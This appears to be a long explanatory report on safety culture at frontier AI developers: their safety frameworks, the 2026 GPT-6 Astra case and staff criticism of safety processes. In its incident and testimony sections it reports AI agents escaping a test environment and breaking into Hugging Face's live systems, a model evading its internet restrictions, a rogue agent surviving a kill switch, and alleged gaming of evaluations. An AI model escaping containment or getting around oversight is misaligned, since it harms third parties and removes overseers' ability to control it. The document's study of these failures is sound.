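# Safety culture at frontier AI developers and how staff see the safety rules

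## What are safety culture and safety rules at an AI developer?

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determines how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. An organisation can have extensive safety rules and still have a poor safety culture if its staff skip inconvenient tests whenever a deadline is close and their managers let them. The concept comes from nuclear power and now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies wrote most of their safety rules themselves, from about 2023 onwards, and they mostly judge their own compliance.

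### Where the term came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first used the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People in the nuclear industry used the term without an agreed meaning until 1991, when the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture*. It defined safety culture as the mix of traits and attitudes, in a company and its staff, that makes safety at a nuclear plant "an overriding priority" and ensures that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

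"Overriding" is a demanding word, because the group wanted plant operators to state in writing that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. Management was to provide the policies, money and clear lines of responsibility, and individual staff were to respond to these thoughtfully. The group thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It also expected every manager who read its description to reply that their company already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination, on the theory that attitudes can't be seen directly but have visible effects.

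James Reason, a psychologist who studied how organisations cause accidents, thought the definition named an ideal and left out how to reach it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued that managers can rarely change what adults value, but can change what they do at work, and that a safety culture grows out of practices. Reason named five components:

- In an informed culture, the people who run a system have current knowledge of the human, technical and organisational factors that make it safe or unsafe.
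- In a reporting culture, people are willing to report their own errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, people trust that they can share safety information without punishment for honest mistakes, and they know which conduct will still bring sanctions.
- In a flexible culture, control passes to the experts on the spot when the pace or the danger rises, and goes back to the normal hierarchy afterwards.
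- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its safety information and carries out large reforms when it needs them.

Reporting, justice, flexibility and learning together produce the informed culture, which Reason treated as more or less the same thing as a safety culture.

Reason used airlines to argue that safety culture affects accident rates. In 1995, a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident differed 42-fold between the world's carriers, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Reason inferred that safety culture explained most of the remaining difference, but conceded that national and company resources also play a part.

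Safety climate is a narrower idea than safety culture and easier to measure. It is the priority that staff, when surveyed, think safety really has at a given time. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) describes these shared perceptions as a guide to the true priority of safety relative to production or quality, whatever the official policy. Climate changes faster than culture. Anthony Washburn, of the Campbell Institute at the US National Safety Council, gives the example of an organisation whose climate looks good while operations run smoothly but may change once they fall behind. A survey at an AI developer could likewise produce different results in a quiet month and in the week before a launch, even if nobody's underlying values had changed.

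### The rules that staff meet

In this report, a safety rule is any internal requirement meant to limit harm. The top-level rule is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during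 development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are public goals and not hard commitments. An employee who wants to know whether the company has broken a rule therefore has to check first whether the relevant text is a commitment or a goal.

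Developers use capability tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release and sets in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may be near. If the results are unclear, specialists attack the model by hand or outside evaluators run laboratory studies. Testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its refusals.

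In practice, these rules can be very mundane. On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short during the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month interval had ended, and some tests lacked basic prompting techniques that bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, said the delay had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. The change may well have been sensible, but the company also relaxed a deadline after missing it, and two colleagues could interpret that in opposite ways.

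After testing, a group of senior staff conducts a launch review, reading the results and advising on release. The developer then publishes a safety report, often called a "system card", alongside the model. It describes the tests, the results and the safeguards.

Security and access rules probably affect more working days than any of the other rules, and every control takes up somebody's time. They mainly protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written for regulators, lists encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, screening of personnel and monitoring for unusual activity by insiders. Models run in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with restricted connections to the outside. Anthropic published similar plans in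 2024, which would require an engineer to give a reason and get a colleague's approval for temporary access to the weights.

Under OpenAI's response plan, an employee, an automated monitor or a user can raise an incident. Response teams then grade its severity, look for the root cause and determine whether the law requires a report. Breaches of the safety framework itself are reported through separate channels. Anthropic lets staff report them anonymously and choose among recipients who include at least one executive outside the responsible officer's reporting line. It updates its board on these reports every quarter. OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns, and its employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the review group's recommendation.

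### One model from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how the steps fit together and who holds the power to stop at each.

In the summer of 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and other coverage described a break-in by a different unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI halted frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It also widened its monitoring, and automated detectors now follow the model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security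 boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

During training, working-level staff have the power to stop a run, and the default favours stopping. Whether they would use that power at night, on an expensive run, depends on the safety culture as well as the written rule. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

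The next step was testing. Under the framework, staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper tests. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

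An outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI strictly complied with its 2025 framework or reasonably improvised. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described a partial halt, in which some Astra training and evaluation ran under stricter security while many other workloads stayed paused. In its defence, OpenAI had at that point found only that Astra might be Critical, and the requirement lapses once the safeguards are specified. However, OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Axios reported on August 18 that the update was still in progress.

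On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said the safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake and slow or stop customers' tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI released the model and published its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first public warning.

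The framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it has no veto, and OpenAI states that leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse leadership's decision. An engineer who thinks a launch is a mistake can object through the channels described above but cannot block it.

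At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Outside reviewers have a smaller guaranteed role. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model must go to an independent reviewer, and that "highly capable" is a very high bar. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, which Anthropic commits to carrying out.

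### Which rules have the law behind them

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will similarly require developers to publish a framework, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which also covers risk culture.

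The law does not require every rule described above. OpenAI (2026) presents the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. However, OpenAI has designated a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California law, and only the *Preparedness Framework* contains the instruction to halt development at Critical. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. As far as one can tell from these texts, then, the most consequential promise in the Astra case was company policy, which the company can rewrite. Monitoring during training is not a legal requirement either, and in *Pacing our model development* OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 to require it.

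### The commercial setting

All these rules compete with production pressure, the push to deliver on time and at low cost. In late 2026 the most direct source of this pressure is rival releases, since customers can try another company's model during an extra month of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this concern into their frameworks. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Heavy spending also creates revenue targets. OpenAI, for example, has joined a data centre project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts, and needs revenue to cover the cost of computing on that scale.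 A stock market listing, or preparation for one, adds outside investors who expect growth on a schedule and may take a postponed launch as bad news. Employees who hold shares in their company, including those in charge of the safety rules, also stand to lose money, at least in the short run, from a delay they themselves argue for. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, whose duties include setting risk thresholds and determining when a release needs restrictions, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. Shares could also make their holders more careful, since a catastrophe would presumably destroy their value, but delayed launches are much more frequent than catastrophes.

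## What do staff at AI developers say about their companies' safety processes?

Staff at frontier AI developers have publicly criticised their employers' approach to safety since at least 2024, and the criticism intensified sharply in the second half of 2026. Most of it comes from people who resign and explain why, or from current employees who speak to reporters on condition of anonymity. Staff who are content with how their company tests its models have little reason to do either. Much of the testimony also concerns AI in general rather than any particular safety rule, and an employee who believes that AI may kill everyone can still believe that the company follows its own rules.

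### The first complaints, in 2024

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), published in TIME in March 2024, describes an early collection of complaints from a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. Gladstone's team spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published some of the employees' concerns without naming the people or their companies. Employees were only some of the experts consulted, and several of the published concerns came from a single person.

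One employee worried that their lab had what the report called a "lax approach to safety" because the lab did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab's containment measures were too weak to hold an AI system that could do most human tasks, which the lab expected to build soon. According to the report, many technical staff at frontier labs privately judged that their security could not stop a determined and sophisticated thief. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed that it was gaming its evaluations. Developers who know the test questions in advance can adjust a model until it passes, and teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour.

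These are serious complaints about processes. If the last is true, the test results that senior staff at that lab read before a launch were almost worthless. But outsiders can't check it, because they don't know which lab to ask for the records. The four companies did not immediately respond to TIME. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project as a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so satisfied employees were unlikely to take part. However, Harris also said that many of these people had thought about going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did, so public criticism may understate the concern among staff.

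Two months later, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, criticized the company under his own name. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and Leike led the company's "Superalignment" team with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Sutskever had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. The team's two leaders left in the same week with opposite public verdicts, though people leaving a job have many reasons to be polite.

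Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful as evidence than his famous remark about shiny products, because it could be checked against OpenAI's usage records. Lawfare recounts that OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the Superalignment team, and Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare concluded from the episode that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That may be too strong, since a company that is short of chips can give too few to a team it values, though the fixed share was presumably meant to prevent this. OpenAI dissolved the team after its two leaders left.

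### The Hugging Face break-in

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) coordinated with one another, escaped the test environment and broke into live systems at Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's "most severe" incident to date, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* (2026). Staff had worried about containment since at least the Gladstone interviews.

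The best account of how they reacted is a New York Times report from September 2026, which The Irish Times also carried. The reporters spoke to twelve employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Nine of them said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the break-in to discuss what to do, and many of those present agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. Six said that by September some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

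In late July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a milder request, a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Fortune). The signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They are the largest group in any of the testimony, but they were self-selected. The letter also asked for a way to slow the whole industry, so a signature doesn't show what the signer thinks of the tests and reviews at their own company.

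### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, 27, had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model and the one that uses the most computing power. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they expected every rival to be less responsible.

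Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic is the best known in the industry, said he left because of the direction of the whole field rather than any one product, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo* (2026), a Czech report that draws on CNN. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular safety rule. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had joined the company because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises that interview in Greek. Coxon concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

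Coxon was also not especially well placed to judge that work. Estimates of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, and his job was to make models more capable. The blogger paddo collected these doubts in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) but thinks they matter less than his colleagues' support for him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI models, and the researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marks added, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees are more concerned.

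One of Coxon's central claims was about opinion inside the companies. In the English text in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is out, and that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". His colleagues Hubinger and Marks are good witnesses to that, at least for the people they work with. Their posts are much weaker evidence on whether Anthropic skips tests or overrules reviewers. Hubinger said that the company was trying its best and had no plan for aligning superintelligence that was clearly on track.

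Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and pointed to its safeguards and its tests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him." The day before, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. paddo was unimpressed, because Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, and Amodei ruled out a halt to training in his essay. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo, but two people who attended a staff meeting there told the New York Times that Altman was willing to slow down alongside rival labs.

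It is unclear whether the summer changed what staff believed or only what they were willing to say. Coxon said that the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents had increased his concern, but described the change as mostly gradual and emotional until "it kind of snapped". Other testimony suggests that the fear was already there. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the response a preference cascade, in which people start to voice a privately held view once they see others doing so.

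The journalist Jasmine Sun had heard similar worries before July. In an interview with Qureshi recorded on June 4, 2026, Sun described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, both friends and strangers. Almost none knew what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected so many jobs to disappear. Sun also found that "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster, had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. The break-in therefore probably made an existing worry more urgent and less embarrassing to admit. Measuring how much each of these contributed would require a survey from before July, with the same questions repeated afterwards.

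### What unnamed staff told reporters in the autumn

Two Axios reports from the autumn rely mostly on unnamed sources and give quite different accounts of how much power staff have. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that a small group of elite researchers was influencing company policy. She does not say how many people she interviewed. Researchers and employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson called internal debate "a good thing", but said the company's policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology.

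If the researchers are right, some OpenAI staff can object to a decision and win, but these staff are unusual. Curi notes that the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company will be reluctant to upset them. An ordinary engineer who complains about a rushed test may not get the same hearing. The day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

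In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. This description could include outsiders, so the number of staff among them is unknown. The sources said many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its most powerful unreleased models, which had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

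Some people estimated that "many" of their colleagues held these views, but people usually talk most with colleagues who agree with them. The fear about profits is also a prediction about decisions that executives had not yet made. By contrast, staff could directly observe the difficulty of containing models in tests, and it fits what happened in July.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed that its staff were worried.

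### David Robinson on trial and error

The most detailed public criticism of safety processes in 2026 came from David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. On October 3, he published an essay in the Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

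Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards in response. He told NPR that this had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy, meaning backup layers that keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

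Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn if each error is small enough to recover from and staff have time to absorb the lesson before the next launch. Robinson thought both conditions were failing. As models become more capable, a mistake may be impossible to undo. He also described a company in "perpetual sprints" from one launch to the next, which leaves little time for careful planning. He wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures". Asianet Newsable reports that he pointed to the swarm of agents and to a model that got around its restrictions on internet access. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he also cited a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

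*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". On this account, the fault lies in the company's pace and habits rather than in individuals, and hiring more conscientious people wouldn't fix it. Robinson looked to nuclear power and aviation for better habits. Tom's Hardware adds that he felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible.

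An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Constantin notes that in the same week as Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This supports the company's reply and shows that deadlines do not always override its tests.

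But the reply only partly answers Robinson's argument. The summer's training pauses came after agents had already broken out, which fits his claim that the company reacts after something fails. The shelved launch is better evidence for OpenAI, because the test stopped the model before customers had it. Knowing which is typical would require a longer record of such cases, including those where a worrying result did not stop a launch. Robinson's essay is also the judgement of one person, who was well placed to judge but had decided to leave.

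### Favourable accounts

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, described the company as taking safety more seriously than its critics suppose. He wrote his long personal essay, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), three weeks after leaving, and only one paragraph of it is about safety. He reported "a large number of people working to develop safety systems". Most of the effort he saw went into practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Fewer people worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as an AI that seeks power. He wrote that most of the safety work was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to get it out.

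This last point is a plausible reason outsiders might underrate OpenAI. It also helps explain how the essay and Leike's complaint could both be accurate, since a company can employ plenty of people to stop today's chatbots from giving harmful answers and still leave its long-term alignment team short of computing power.

French-Owen and Robinson also describe the same fast pace, and because they feel very differently about it, their description is probably accurate. French-Owen helped launch Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a small team built in seven weeks. The team worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. the night before the launch to get it running. French-Owen called the launch one of the highlights of his career and praised a culture in which people start projects without asking permission. Robinson thought the sprinting made care impossible.

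The essay has its own limits as evidence. French-Owen worked on a product and left before the failures of 2026. He also wrote that he might one day go back, so he had some reason to be kind to the company. He warned that OpenAI's teams differ so much that there is no single experience of working there. A headcount shows that the company spends money on safety, but not whether staff still follow safety rules when a deadline is close.

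The most favorable testimony about Anthropic comes from people who are also worried about it, which arguably makes it more credible. Coxon called its efforts sincere when he resigned, and Hubinger thinks it is doing its best, though he leads part of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing from outside the company, calls its safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei has defended the company by listing decisions that cost it money, including a delay to its Mythos model and very strict filtering of biological content.

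There is less testimony about Google DeepMind. Its staff took part in the meetings after the Hugging Face break-in, and one employee, Andreas Kirsch, wrote in September of being "worried that AI will kill us all". Neither fact is about how the company tests or reviews its models, so neither is a basis for judging its safety processes.

### Complaints about rules and fears about AI

At least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote a letter about "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI, and about constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The remark about pressure might refer to safety rules, but this is unclear. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over advertisements in ChatGPT.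 Hitzig's complaint is much more specific, but it concerns a product decision rather than a broken or weakened safety rule.

Complaints about the safety processes themselves are a small part of what staff have said in public. They concern weak containment and security, gamed tests, a research team that did not get the computing power it was promised, and launches too close together to allow for care. Each complaint implies a remedy, and someone with access to the company's records could investigate most of them. A statement such as Hubinger's 10 percent cannot be investigated in the same way, because it is a personal estimate of how AI development as a whole will turn out, which depends on unsolved technical problems and on what other companies and governments do.

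Such fears are also common among people who don't work under a company's safety rules. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in general by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is not far from these estimates, made four years earlier, so it should not be read as a judgment of Anthropic's tests.

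Fear among staff might be a good sign. In what Reason calls an informed culture, people know what could go wrong, and it would be stranger if staff at a company that expects to build dangerous systems were relaxed about it. But the fears do have some bearing on the safety rules. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and can only nudge them towards better behaviour. If so, a company could follow all its rules and still not be safe, and an employee who knows this may well find the rules inadequate without having seen anyone break them.

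### Why the testimony cannot give a percentage

We can't tell from the testimony what share of staff are critical of their company's safety processes, and even a proper survey might not show it. Suppose a developer sends a questionnaire to all 400 of its staff, 100 people answer, and 60 of those are critical. That is 60 percent of the people who answered, but nobody knows what the other 300 think. The share among all staff could be anywhere from 15 percent (60 out of 400), if none of those 300 are critical, to 90 percent (360 out of 400), if all of them are.

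The gap between these limits is 75 percentage points, the same as the share of staff who did not answer. The two are always equal, so narrowing the range to 10 points without making assumptions would require answers from 90 percent of staff. Analysts can make assumptions instead. If the 300 who did not answer are half as likely to be critical as those who did, the true share of critical staff is 37.5 percent. If they are just as likely, it is 60 percent. Analysts can't tell from the answers which assumption is right.

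The press reports give limits on how many employees hold a view, but these are too wide to be useful. The New York Times spoke to a dozen people at four companies, and OpenAI alone had more than 3,000 employees in 2025. Adding the two dozen people Axios spoke to could count some people twice. The signatures on the July letter give a minimum number of employees who wanted a way to slow down, but the number who wanted one and didn't sign could be small or very large.

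It is unclear which way the testimony is biased. Critics are probably overrepresented, because reporters look for people with something to reveal and staff who are satisfied with a launch review have less reason to speak out. But Harris's interviewees expected to lose influence if they spoke publicly, and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Some critics are therefore missing too, and we can't tell from the testimony how many.

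## How does commercial pressure change safety decisions?

Commercial pressure can weaken an organisation's safety decisions even if nobody chooses to be unsafe. Staff and managers make small adjustments to meet a deadline or a budget. Each adjustment looks reasonable compared with the one before, and if nothing goes wrong, it becomes normal practice. Safety researchers developed this explanation from accidents in spaceflight, aviation and heavy industry. It fits several decisions at AI developers since 2024, but fits less well with two training pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI in 2026.

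### How organisations drift towards danger

The classic model comes from *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a 1997 paper by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He pictured everyday work as a point moving within three limits. Past the first, the organisation fails financially; past the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and past the third, the work is unsafe. Managers avoid financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the same job. Together, these daily pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

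People notice the financial and workload limits well before they reach them, because budget overruns appear in the accounts and exhausted teams complain. They usually don't see the limit of safe operation until somebody crosses it. Rasmussen thought that backup protections could make this worse, because a worker who bypasses one of several defences sees no bad effect and concludes that the shortcut is fine. A safety campaign can move work away from the limit for a while, but the work drifts back towards it when the campaign ends.

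Suppose a team at an AI developer has 20 days to test a model and agrees, at each of the next four launches, to finish a fifth faster than last time. By the fourth launch, it has about eight days. The team compares each plan only with the previous launch, and nobody ever proposes cutting testing time by 60 percent, which would probably meet resistance.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this kind of change the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as how people come to see breaking a safety norm as normal because doing so has repeatedly not led to disaster.

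In the years before the Challenger disaster, engineers found eroded O-rings after several shuttle flights and documented them openly. These rubber seals kept hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets. But each shuttle had come home, and over time engineers and managers came to treat some erosion as an acceptable risk. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the seals would fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

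At a launch review, those who wanted to fly normally had to show that it was safe. That night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't, because they had little data on the seals at such low temperatures. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the presidential commission on the accident that he had realised only days afterwards how completely the roles had changed. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, because the side that carries it then loses, so shifting it to the engineers was enough to turn a delay into a launch. Barkett and colleagues attribute the shift to a schedule that had already slipped several times.

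The earlier flights also made the shuttle seem safer than they had shown it to be. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission, after 24 successes. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, 24 straight successes would still have happened about 38 percent of the time (0.96 to the power of 24). Barkett and colleagues call the inference from past success to safety logically invalid, which is slightly too strong. The record did rule out an extremely dangerous shuttle, because 24 straight successes would have been very unlikely if the risk had been 1 in 5. But it could not rule out one that would fail within a few years.

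In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, whereas in the more familiar account, executives weigh lives against money and choose the money. If she is right, putting more ethical people in charge would not have helped much, because they would have seen the same flight record and faced the same schedule.

### The 737 MAX and self-certification

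Boeing's 737 MAX shows what happens when a company under this kind of pressure also checks much of its own work. After Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the existing 737. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper, and Boeing could certify the result as a variant, which spared airlines expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

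MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nominally oversaw the safety analysis, but Boeing employees acting as the agency's authorised representatives carried out much of it. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that found FAA managers had overridden agency engineers who objected to the certification process. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing argued to regulators that the system had worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46, although the MAX version had important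 differences that pilots did not know about.

### Four mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from the Challenger disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (when an organisation's divisions keep safety information from reaching the people who need it) and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that AI developers have all four at once.

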